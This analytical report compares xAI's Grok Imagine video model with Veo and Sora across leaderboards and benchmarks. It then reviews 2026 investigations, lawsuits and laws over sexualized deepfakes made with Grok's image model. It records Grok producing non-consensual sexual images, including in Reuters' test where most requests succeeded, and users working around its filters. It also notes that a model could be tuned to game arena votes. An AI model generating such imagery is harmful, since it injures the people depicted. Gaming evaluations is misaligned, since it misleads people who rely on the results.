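xAI included Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking in its announcement, as it stood at midnight Pacific time at the start of January 28. xAI's table has Grok Imagine first, Veo 3.1 Fast fourth, Veo 3 fifth, Sora 2 Pro ninth and Sora 2 twelfth. It leaves out seven of the top twelve models and does not show the standard version of Veo 3.1. The omission did not hide a defeat. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, Grok Imagine led both the text-to-video and the image-to-video rankings at launch, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. (The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has a personal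 investment in Artificial Analysis.)

xAI gave no ranks for Arena, whose scores it used only in charts of quality against speed and price. The same article put Grok Imagine fourth in Arena's text-to-video ranking, with 1362 points, against 1371 for Veo 3.1 and 1369 for Sora 2 Pro. In image-to-video it was first with 1400, five points ahead of Veo 3.1.

On February 10, Arena added two 1080p versions of Veo 3.1, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Both ranked above Grok Imagine in text-to-video, which accounts for its fall from fourth to sixth. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) preserves a copy of the rankings from later that month:

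| Model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, 1080p | 1392 ± 15 | 1401 ± 12 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | 1372 ± 15 | 1381 ± 13 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1370 ± 14 | 1395 ± 11 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1368 ± 10 | Not ranked |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1367 ± 12 | 1382 ± 10 |
| Grok Imagine, 720p | 1357 ± 10 | 1402 ± 9 |
| Sora 2 | 1340 ± 9 | Not ranked |
| Grok Imagine, 480p | Not ranked | 1380 ± 9 |

Arena's image-to-video ranking included no version of Sora 2, so Grok Imagine's first place there was a result against Google and not against OpenAI.

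Grok Imagine also came first on Design Arena, another voting site, when it was new. The AI news site Aigazine gave its score as 1351 and, in another article, listed Veo 3.1 Fast at 1297. That gap would mean that Grok Imagine won about 58% of votes between the two. Citing an analyst's post, Aigazine reported that Grok Imagine later led Design Arena's video, image-to-video and video editing categories, although its video score had slipped to 1327 by then. These results add only modest support because they lack margins of error and a score for Sora 2.

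### Could the voters hear the clips?

At least two of the models in Artificial Analysis's launch ranking, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo, produced no sound. DeepLearning.AI labeled the Kling model's price "without audio", and *BRITE* (2026), a test of video models on implausible scenes, marks sound as not applicable to the Runway model. Artificial Analysis now ranks clips with and without sound separately. If it mixed them in January, the silent models would have been at a serious disadvantage.

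Arena ranks some models both with and without sound, which shows how large that disadvantage is. In text-to-video, Veo 3 scored 1340 with sound and 1256 without it. The 84-point gap means voters would choose the version with sound 62% of the time. Runway Gen-4.5, which ranked near Grok Imagine in accounts of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, joined Arena's in March. Arena (2026) ranked Runway's only entry 18th on March 6, with 1214 points to Grok Imagine's 1358.

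Two other clues support this. In mid-January, the menu on Artificial Analysis's voting page listed one text-to-video and one image-to-video leaderboard, with no separate ones for video with sound. An undated Aigazine article lists Artificial Analysis entries such as "LTX-2 Pro (No Audio)". LTX-2 can make sound, so the firm was rating silent versions of models that can produce audio. The launch ranking therefore almost certainly left out sound, which xAI was advertising as a strength.

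Artificial Analysis's ranking with sound probably began between mid-January and June 2026. It can hardly be older than December 2025, at least in its later form, because it sets its scale by giving 1000 points to Seedance 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model released that month. The page Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shows both rankings as they stood in June:

| Model | With sound | Without sound |
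|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 4th, 1094 ± 9 | Below the top five |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 6th, 1089 ± 9 | Below the top five |
| Sora 2 (December version) | 9th, 1080 ± 9 | Below the top five |
| Grok Imagine | 11th, 1078 ± 9 | 4th, 1233 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13th, 1072 ± 9 | Below the top five |

By then, newer models had pushed Grok Imagine off the top of the ranking for silent clips, but only three models ranked above it. Ten ranked above it for clips with sound, and seven of those were below it or did not appear in the silent ranking.

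Every model in the ranking with sound produces a soundtrack, so Grok Imagine lost these places either because voters liked its sound less than its rivals' or because the prompts suited it less. Artificial Analysis now writes these prompts with dialogue, effects and music in mind, and a model that is weak at dialogue would lose votes on them even if its picture were better.

The two sites' results are similar when voters on both can hear the clips. Grok Imagine was 13 points behind the standard Veo 3.1 on Arena in February and 16 points behind it on Artificial Analysis in June.

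### How firm the scores were

The number after the ± sign is the margin of a 95% confidence interval, so Arena's 1402 ± 9 means that the votes are consistent with a true rating between about 1393 and 1411. Comparing two models requires the margin for the difference between their ratings, which is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins if the errors are independent. For Grok Imagine and the 1080p Veo 3.1 in image-to-video, it is √(9² + 12²) = 15. Grok Imagine led by one point, so the two were tied.

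The true margins of error may be somewhat wider. Artificial Analysis notes that it calculates its intervals as if every vote were independent, although votes by the same person or on the same prompt may be correlated. Arena also publishes the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold, and on March 6, with 33,739 votes, Grok Imagine's range in text-to-video still ran from first to tenth.

Arena labeled Grok Imagine's February scores preliminary, a tag it uses when a model has collected votes anonymously before its release and has not yet had enough new ones since. Testing in advance can inflate a model's score. If a company entered five equally good versions, each with a margin of ±10 points, and released the one that scored highest, luck alone would put that version's score about six points too high on average. There is no evidence that xAI did this, and new votes would correct the error.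 The preliminary scores were sound, since Grok Imagine's text-to-video score barely moved between February and March (1357 to 1358) while its votes doubled. In image-to-video, Aigazine reported that it later had 1406 ± 7 points from more than 49,000 votes.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform rather than general ability. A developer can learn what wins votes there and train for it. The report's concern is about Arena in general, and would apply to Google and OpenAI as much as to xAI.

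Arena ranks each resolution separately, and in image-to-video Grok Imagine scored 22 points higher at 720p than at 480p, which put it in first place instead of sixth. Arena listed only the 480p version on January 28 and added the 720p version to the image-to-video ranking on February 4, so Grok Imagine did not hold first place there at launch. Veo 3.1 gained 22 points in text-to-video at 1080p, a resolution Grok Imagine did not offer.

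The sites also drew votes from different people. Arena's video voting began in a Discord chat community, where users could vote on clips that others requested. The site opened voting to web users in January 2026 and counted both groups' votes from January 21. Since March 10, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote. That person knows what the clip was supposed to show and may vote against a beautiful clip that shows something else. By December 1, Grok Imagine's text-to-video score had fallen to 1340, against 1364 for Veo 3.1 and 1368 for Sora 2 Pro, according to Arena (2026). The change in voters may have contributed to the drop, as may the many new models added to the ranking in between.

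Artificial Analysis let the public vote in January but later moved to evaluators it selects and checks. As of October, its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* counted public votes only if they were for silent clips and cast before January 1, 2026. Any public votes that helped Grok Imagine reach first place in image-to-video at launch therefore no longer count toward its rating. Under the current rules, an evaluator must play each clip for at least eight seconds before voting, and about one comparison in five is a hidden test with an obvious answer. If evaluators fail these tests, the firm discards all their votes from that session.

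Arena's users write their own prompts. Artificial Analysis now has 1,000 prompts for text-to-video with sound and 500 for text-to-video without it, spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and architecture, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip-syncing. A model that excels at popular entertainment but does poorly on product demonstrations would do better on Arena than on Artificial Analysis.

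### The result for each task

The table shows how many points Grok Imagine led or trailed by, with an approximate margin of error for each difference. A difference larger than its margin is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Task and ranking | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1 at 1080p | Sora 2 Pro | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, silent (Artificial Analysis, January) | Ahead | No separate entry | Ahead | Ahead |
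| Text-to-video with sound (Arena, February) | −13 ± 17 | −35 ± 18 | −11 ± 14 | +17 ± 13 |
| Text-to-video with sound (Artificial Analysis, June) | −16 ± 13 | No separate entry | +6 ± 13 | −2 ± 13 |
| Image-to-video (Arena, February) | +7 ± 14 | +1 ± 15 | Not ranked | Not ranked |

In text-to-video without sound, Grok Imagine ranked above Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 at launch and was still ahead of both in June. xAI's table gives ranks but no scores, so the size of the lead in January is unknown.

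Grok Imagine lost to Veo 3.1 on video with sound. Its deficit on Arena alone could be chance, but Artificial Analysis found nearly the same deficit with different voters. The average of the two, with more weight on the more precise one, is about 15 points, plus or minus 10. The 1080p version of Veo 3.1 was further ahead and would have won about 55% of votes against Grok Imagine.

In the rankings for video with sound, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro was slightly ahead of Grok Imagine on one site and slightly behind it on the other, and both differences were within the margin of error. Grok Imagine beat the standard Sora 2 on Arena, but by June it was level on Artificial Analysis with a version OpenAI had released in December.

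In image-to-video, Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 on Artificial Analysis at launch and tied with it for first place on Arena. The tie was a good result for a model that cost much less than Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 Pro.

Editing is harder to judge, because the ranking that Arena opened in March is known mainly for Grok Imagine's narrow lead over a Kling model. The best comparison with Google comes from *V2V-Bench* (2026), which tested Grok, Veo 3.1 and Open-Sora 2 (an open model unrelated to OpenAI's Sora 2) on editing existing videos. Both the automatic scores and the human judges rated Grok best at preserving the original's layout, content and timing. When asked to replace an object, Veo 3.1 did so but also changed the person's pose. The human judges rated Veo highly for aesthetic quality, picture quality and smooth motion. Grok Imagine was therefore probably the better choice for changing one thing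 in a clip, though someone who cared mainly about how the result looked might have preferred Veo.

### What votes on short clips leave out

A clip can win an arena vote and still be unusable, because voters only pick which of two clips they like better. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (January 2026) reported that in about a third of dance clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and two other leading models, the dancer's appearance changed from frame to frame and there were abnormal movements or limbs. The Markup did not test Grok Imagine.

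Votes are also a poor guide to whether objects move correctly. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) simulated simple physical events, such as a ball dropping or two objects rolling down ramps and colliding. It gave eight video models the first frame of each simulation and a short description, then compared their clips with the simulations. The test covers 100 examples and ten measurements.

One of these is the distance between where each object was and where it should have been, divided by how far the objects should have moved. Grok Imagine averaged 2.30, against 2.47 for Veo 3.1 and 1.98 for the best model, Seedance 2.0 Fast. For an object that should fall 60 centimeters, a score of 2.30 would correspond to a typical error of about 1.4 meters. Some of the error may come from the software that estimates depth from the finished clip, but it processed every model's clips the same way.

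Grok Imagine did better than Veo 3.1 on nine of the ten measurements, including how steady the background stayed and how well objects kept their appearance. Veo 3.1 was better only on depth. Most of the gaps were small and the measurements overlap, so the count of nine overstates Grok Imagine's lead. Videos also scored higher for matching one particular simulation, although a ball could bounce differently and still obey the laws of physics. The results are still useful evidence that Grok Imagine's high place in image-to-video reflected more than how polished its videos looked. Sora 2 was not in the test.

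Jain and Wu's results suggest that a convincing picture doesn't guarantee correct motion. Across the eight models, those whose frames most resembled the simulation tended to have the largest errors in movement, with a correlation of 0.89. Wan 2.2 had the best visual match and one of the larger errors in movement. The two Seedance models had the worst visual match and the most accurate movement. This doesn't prove that arenas reward bad physics, because human voters don't score clips by visual similarity to a simulation.

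Qian and colleagues trained an AI model to judge whether a video's sound matches its picture. Twenty people made about 306,000 comparisons between soundtracks that ten programs had generated for 2,267 real videos. The AI model's choice matched the human choice in 72% of pairs. The researchers then used it to score clips that six video models had made from 185 prompts, and Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored highest. They call xAI's entry "Grok-3", a chatbot's name. They probably tested some version of Grok Imagine, but it is unclear which. The result is consistent with Grok Imagine's lower rank in votes with sound, but it is too ambiguous to settle the matter.

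Grok Imagine's rivals were also far from perfect at sound. In *BRITE*, Sora 2 scored 0.76 for the sound itself and 0.55 for synchronization with the picture, while Veo 3.1 scored 0.69 and 0.63. *VABench* (2026) rated speech from the older Veo 3 clearer than Sora 2's. A single rating "with sound" combines these qualities, though a filmmaker who needs clear dialogue might want a different model from one who needs a well-timed explosion.

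Arena voters can reward a clip for following the prompt, but they don't have to check every detail. The reviewer dantaylorwatt checked such details in *AI video supertest*, which gave 15 models the same five difficult prompts in early 2026. One prompt was for a delivery scooter in the English city of Bath with a slogan on its box. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 spelled the slogan correctly, but Grok Imagine did not. For another prompt, the models had to animate a picture of three British men discussing the weather. Grok Imagine gave lines to the wrong men. Veo 3.1 had them speak in turn, though some lip movements were misplaced. Sora 2 produced plausible dialogue but replaced the men in the picture, possibly because OpenAI restricts the use of real people's likenesses.

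The reviewer named Veo 3.1 the overall winner, and Grok Imagine won none of the five challenges. Five prompts are too few for a ranking, and OpenRouter later found Grok Imagine among the best at keeping a shop sign legible, nearly the opposite of the scooter result. The mix-up over who speaks is more informative, because voters can mark a model down for that kind of mistake only if they can hear the clip.

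## Investigations, lawsuits and new laws, January to December 2026

When xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 on February 2, 2026, authorities in Britain, the European Union, Canada, France and California were already investigating X or xAI over the sexualized images from the previous weeks. The next day, French investigators searched X's offices in Paris, and Britain's Information Commissioner opened investigations into both companies. By early December, Canada's privacy commissioner was the only one of these authorities known to have reached a finding.

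Social Media Today questioned the timing of the release for this reason, and eWeek mentioned the same background in its coverage of the launch. They objected to xAI's judgment rather than the legality of the release, since none of the authorities is known to have ordered xAI to hold back a new version.

| Authority | Opened | Main question | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK media regulator) | January 12 | Did X protect British users from illegal content? | Open, with no provisional decision by October 14 |
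| California's attorney general | January 14 | Did xAI break state law? | No outcome known |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | January 15 | Did the companies have consent, and was their purpose appropriate? | Violation found on June 11, not resolved |
| European Commission | January 26 | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Undecided on December 3 |
| Paris prosecutors | Earlier, then extended to sexual deepfakes | Did X or its managers commit crimes? | Musk missed a hearing on April 20 |
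| UK Information Commissioner | February 3 | Did the companies handle personal data lawfully? | No outcome known |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February | Did X comply with EU data protection law? | No outcome known |

### One model, three services

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains that X Corp. provides the chatbot inside X, while xAI runs the Grok account and the separate app and website. The edit button that X introduced in December sent users to grok.com, where xAI's service altered the picture. Users could then download it or post it on X. A single picture could therefore involve both companies, and a law about social networks might cover only the posting on X.

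All three services used the same image model. In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognizable in an edited picture. So the images that set off the investigations came from Grok Imagine's image model, before the release of version 1.0. None of the authorities has published a finding about videos made with version 1.0.

### Britain

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. The act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once X knows about it. The act classes both intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material as priority illegal content. Ofcom is examining whether X had adequate systems, so it doesn't need to show that X intended any of the pictures.

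Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained why its case covered X but not the Grok app. The act regulates search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. If a chatbot makes a picture or video for one user without searching the web, the duties on illegal content generally don't apply. Pornographic output requires an age check, and Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over that requirement. But Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" in the separate app.

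xAI had released version 1.0 in that app the day before. If someone used it to make a sexual video of a colleague and kept the video on a phone, Ofcom could not pursue xAI for failing to prevent it. If the same person posted the video on X, X's duties applied.

The Information Commissioner's investigations are broader in that they cover Grok's development as well as its use. The Commissioner is examining whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently and had suitable safeguards. Data protection law applies when a company processes someone's photo, whether or not anyone publishes the result.

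Ofcom also gave notice of a "behavioural audit" on February 17, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* describes researchers using the regulator's accounts and devices to examine X and the version of Grok inside it during February and March. The results could be valuable evidence about the safeguards after the release, but Ofcom has not published them, and the audit did not include the separate Grok app.

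Ofcom gave its latest update on October 14. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then set aside, without a finding, the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

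Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator was still gathering evidence. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and give X a chance to respond before ruling. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued one, though it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties, which makes a ruling sound closer than it was.

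### The European Union and Ireland

The European Commission opened its case against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover the system that selects posts for users.

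Articles 34 and 35 of the act require a very large platform to look for "systemic" risks in its services, such as the spread of illegal content, and then take measures against them (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X had already put picture requests to the Grok account behind a paywall and announced further restrictions, but an official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

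Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compared X's three annual risk reports with what happened. None of the reports assessed Grok as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X a "low risk item", because X considered its controls sufficient. Grok couldn't make pictures before August 2024, so its omission is easier to excuse in the earliest report than in the latest.

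Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X had to assess. X could answer that Grok is a separate product and did not belong in the reports. Vergnolle's argument is strong for the chatbot inside X and for the account that posts in its threads. It is weaker for videos that people make in the separate app and never post, although X's edit button led straight to that service. If the Commission accepts the argument, platforms will no longer be able to leave built-in AI tools out of their risk reports.

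Vergnolle is less careful about the scale of the harm, writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualized images, and not all of them were necessarily illegal. The Commission doesn't need an exact number to decide whether X assessed the risk.

The case was still undecided on December 3. Vergnolle warns that if the Commission cannot enforce the act against clearly illegal material, it will have even more trouble with disinformation or addictive design. The US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the act less strictly.

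Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a separate inquiry in February under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It cited Article 5, which sets out general principles such as fairness; Article 6, which requires a legal basis for using personal data; Article 25, which requires companies to design data protection into their products; and Article 35, which requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing.

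Article 35 may be the most difficult provision for X. Canada's commissioner found that X Corp. had assessed Aurora's privacy impact but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after that model replaced Aurora. X may have given the Irish regulator other documents, so this finding does not settle the Irish case.

By March 3, Irish police had 244 investigations into individual reports about Grok images, up from 200 in mid-January. About half concerned child sexual abuse material.

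### The criminal investigation in Paris

The Paris case began with complaints that X had manipulated its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently. Prosecutors later extended it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. French ministers had reported Grok's images to prosecutors on January 2, calling them "manifestly illegal." On February 3, the prosecutors' cybercrime team searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency.

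The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on April 20, and called other X employees as witnesses. Musk did not attend. The prosecutors' office told the BBC it had noted that the people it had summoned were absent and that this would not stop the investigation.

Le Monde reported in March, in an article that Vergnolle cites, that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. Musk shared bikini pictures during the surge, and X's head of product announced record use of the site a few days later. These facts are consistent with the suspicion, but also with Musk finding the pictures funny and X benefiting by accident. The suspicion would matter in court because it concerns intent, while most of the other cases are about inadequate precautions.

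### Canada's finding against X and xAI

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published findings on June 11 under PIPEDA, the country's privacy law for businesses. He had investigated whether X Corp. and xAI had valid consent to use people's photos for sexualized deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider it appropriate to offer an image service that could produce them.

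The commissioner first had to establish that PIPEDA's consent rules applied to fakes. The law protects information about an identifiable person, and a deepfake appears to be about someone even though the scene never happened. Companies must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people wouldn't expect them to use it that way, or if the use carries a meaningful risk of serious harm. All three applied. Someone who posts a vacation photo doesn't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual picture, and that picture could damage their reputation, make them lose a job or expose them to blackmail.

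The companies acknowledged they had no process for obtaining consent. They argued that they didn't need one because "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users made the pictures for personal and artistic purposes, which the law doesn't cover. The commissioner rejected both arguments. Users supply the photo and the instruction, but the companies collect both and process them with a tool they built, host and offer commercially.

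On the second question, the commissioner weighed four factors:

- how sensitive the information is,
- whether the companies have a legitimate need for the practice,
- whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same at a comparable cost,
- whether the benefits outweigh the loss of privacy.

Dufresne accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that could make sexualized deepfakes of real people without their consent. With better safeguards from the start, they could have offered much the same product with less harm.

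xAI's own risk assessment had mentioned that people might use its model for sexual exploitation and blackmail. But it rated the occasional sexualized deepfake a "low" risk, partly because it limited how much people could do without logging in, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. It also left out the Grok account on X, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing features. The commissioner disagreed because the account posted its pictures in public threads.

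The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on December 28 and started X's crisis protocol that day. They did not introduce technical barriers until January 8. All 4.4 million images in the New York Times count, sexualized or not, date from this interval. X Corp. nevertheless wrote in its updated assessment that the incident showed how effective the protocol was.

Neither X Corp. nor xAI could show how well its later measures worked. In March, X Corp. reported that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the starting number. It had removed 126 posts with non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material after reports from users in Canada. That figure counts only successful complaints in one country, so it is a poor guide to how many such posts there were. xAI said it had no reliable method of producing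 a comparable figure for its app and website, which would also mean it had no reliable way to tell whether its safeguards there were working.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine in all of the companies' products until they could show their safeguards were sufficient. The recommendation therefore covered video and version 1.0, although the evidence was mostly about still pictures. The companies refused, saying the measures they had already taken made a suspension unnecessary. They accepted the other recommendations, which included annual audits by an independent firm, regular monitoring for deepfakes, and a formal process for identifying privacy risks in new products.

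They could refuse because under PIPEDA only the Federal Court, not the commissioner, can impose fines or binding orders. Dufresne classified the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. "These measures should've been put in place at the outset," he said, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

xAI listed the March paywall for Imagine among its measures. This gives some support to users who had suspected that deepfakes were the reason for the paywall, but the company also had good reason to present a commercial decision to a regulator as a safeguard.

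### California and the lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 into whether xAI had violated state law, citing an "avalanche of reports" of sexual material made without consent. On January 23, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. California does not appear to have filed charges or reached a settlement by early December.

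People depicted in the images did not wait for the authorities:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | January 15, New York | Grok users made sexualized fakes from her photos, including one of her as a child |
| Three teenagers from Tennessee | March 16, California | A Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge |
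| City of Baltimore | March 25 | xAI violated consumer protections |
| Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament | June 3 | Misuse of private information through sexualized fakes |

The teenagers are asking for damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. A lawsuit that The Guardian reported in September, and that Vergnolle also cites, accuses xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material. This is a more serious allegation than having weak filters, and proving it would probably require access to the training data, which xAI has not disclosed. None of these cases appears to have led to a judgment by early December.

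### Is the generator a defective product?

Some plaintiffs argue that the generator's design was itself defective. In American product liability law, a design can be defective if it creates a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A manufacturer that sells a power saw without a blade guard can't necessarily escape liability by pointing out that the customer's hand slipped, because slips are foreseeable and guards are cheap. The plaintiffs make much the same argument about an image generator without effective filters.

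This theory places the harm earlier than the law on social networks does. If making the picture is already the injury, deleting posts and suspending accounts comes too late, and the question becomes what the company did before release. The theory would also cover a video that never left the Grok app.

There is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable. xAI's risk assessment mentioned sexual exploitation, and in August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America had warned the company's regulators that a flood of deepfakes could follow if xAI allowed the spicy setting for uploaded photos. There is also evidence of a reasonable alternative, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused when Reuters gave them the same or nearly identical requests. An amended complaint that Vergnolle cites makes the same point, alleging that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

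xAI's main defense is that users are responsible, as it told the Canadian commissioner. They did choose the photos and write the instructions, and many of them knew exactly what they were doing. But a user's guilt doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer if the misuse was predictable. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the Canadian finding as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as for the intended use of their products. It is not a precedent for American courts, but the commissioner's question about less intrusive methods closely resembles the one about alternative designs.

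American law offers other defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. This protection suits X, which hosts users' posts, better than xAI, whose model makes the picture. Still, a company could argue that the user provided the essential content by uploading the photo and describing the change. It could also argue that software is not a product in the traditional sense, or that an order against a generator would restrict lawful expression.

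The last objection has some merit if an order is broad. A ban on all altered pictures of real people, for example, would also block satire and harmless edits. The teenagers' request to stop child sexual abuse images would not restrict any lawful use.

The comparison with a blade guard is also imperfect because a guard works the same way each time, while a filter has to interpret requests and will make mistakes. A court would therefore have to decide how many failures are reasonable. The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had worked around their safeguards. An occasional success by a determined user would be weak evidence of a defect, but 45 successes in 55 attempts, as in Reuters' first test, would be much stronger.

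### Tests of the safeguards

Reuters published that test in February, but it covered only still images and took place before version 1.0 was released, so the results are not direct evidence about the new video model.

The Canadian findings make Reuters' results look worse for xAI. The company told the commissioner that it had stopped the Grok account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on January 8, and had extended the same barriers to the chatbot inside X, the separate app and the website on January 14. Reuters began testing the chatbot on January 14 and succeeded in most attempts over the next two days, and again two weeks later. The barriers probably helped in public replies, where AI Forensics found a sharp drop by January 13 and 14, but they did not work reliably in the chatbot.

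On June 11, the day of the Canadian findings, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. The report came after the release of version 1.0, but it doesn't show how often new requests succeeded, which Reuters had measured, because hosted files don't reveal how many requests Grok refused. A file that is still online may also be older than the latest filters, though xAI would still have failed to find and remove it. People who make a picture or video in the separate app can share a link that lets others open it, so material can spread without appearing in X's public threads.

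In October, The News International repeated Reuters' finding without giving the dates of the test, which was more than eight months old. By then, xAI had put Imagine behind a paywall and reported new filters for clothing changes and images of minors. No published test with a known number of attempts shows how version 1.0 handled requests for sexual videos of real people. The annual audits that the companies promised Canada could fill part of this gap if they are published.

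### New laws in Britain and Canada

Since February 6, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Sharing such images was already illegal. Parliament passed the new offense in 2025, before the Grok scandal, and the government announced during the scandal, on January 12, that it would bring the law into force. The offense applies to the person who requests the image and does little to change what companies must build into their generators.

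The government also planned to ban apps whose purpose is to undress people, and to close the gap that kept Ofcom from investigating the Grok app. On February 16, City AM reported that Starmer had warned that "no platform gets a free pass" and intended to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal law bill, C-16, to cover AI-generated intimate images, including "nearly nude" ones. The "nearly nude" wording matters because many of the pictures on X showed people in bikinis or underwear. Members voted down a proposal to also cover other sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as people covered in blood or bruises. Grok users had also made such pictures in January.

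### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers more than apps made for undressing people. The legal text, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to companies that put an AI system on the market or into service and to those who use it.

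The ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU ban still allows general video generators that have adequate protection. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need technical safeguards against such material, for example ways to detect abuse. The Canadian commissioner was not satisfied with a list of measures and wanted proof that they worked. If EU authorities judge adequacy the same way, xAI will need the kind of figures for Grok Imagine that it could not supply in Canada.

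The ban's wording does not cover some of the images made in January. A realistic fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini probably shows neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, so the first part of the ban would not apply to it. It is less clear whether that part covers images of people in transparent clothing. The ban fits the explicit pictures and videos that AI Forensics recovered from Grok Imagine better than it fits many of the images that the Grok account posted on X.

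Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for the ban as the lawmaker responsible for a package of changes to the AI Act, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Commission had proposed the package without the ban in November 2025, before the surge of images on X. The Grok case probably helped the ban pass, because it showed lawmakers that a mainstream chatbot could do what they had mostly associated with obscure websites. But those websites had existed for years, so Grok was not the only reason.

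Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That criticism is fair where X failed to assess or limit what spread on its own network. But the act deals with platform risks, and an investigation of X might miss cases that the new ban covers, because the ban applies to the generator itself, even when a user keeps the result private.

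Since the same date, companies whose generators were on the EU market before August 2, 2026, have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The marks can help platforms recognize fake videos but don't prevent people from making them.

Enforcement had barely begun in the ban's first days. On December 3, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

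## Newer rivals and Grok Imagine 1.5, February to December 2026

In early March 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 was still first in Arena's image-to-video ranking, according to AIgazine's *Grok Imagine Video Hits #1 on Arena Image-to-Video Leaderboard*. Late in the year, Arena listed it 15th. Its score had barely changed, from 1406 to 1410, so better models had overtaken it.

Version 1.0 never led Arena's text-to-video ranking, but it started close to the top. On March 6, it was 23 points behind the leader, a Google model. With that gap, the leader would win about 53% of votes between the two. By December 1, the gap had grown to 201 points.

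### Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0

The first new rivals came from China within ten days of the release. The video platform Kuaishou announced Kling 3.0 on X on February 4, according to ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing*. At first, only subscribers to Kling's Ultra plan could use it.

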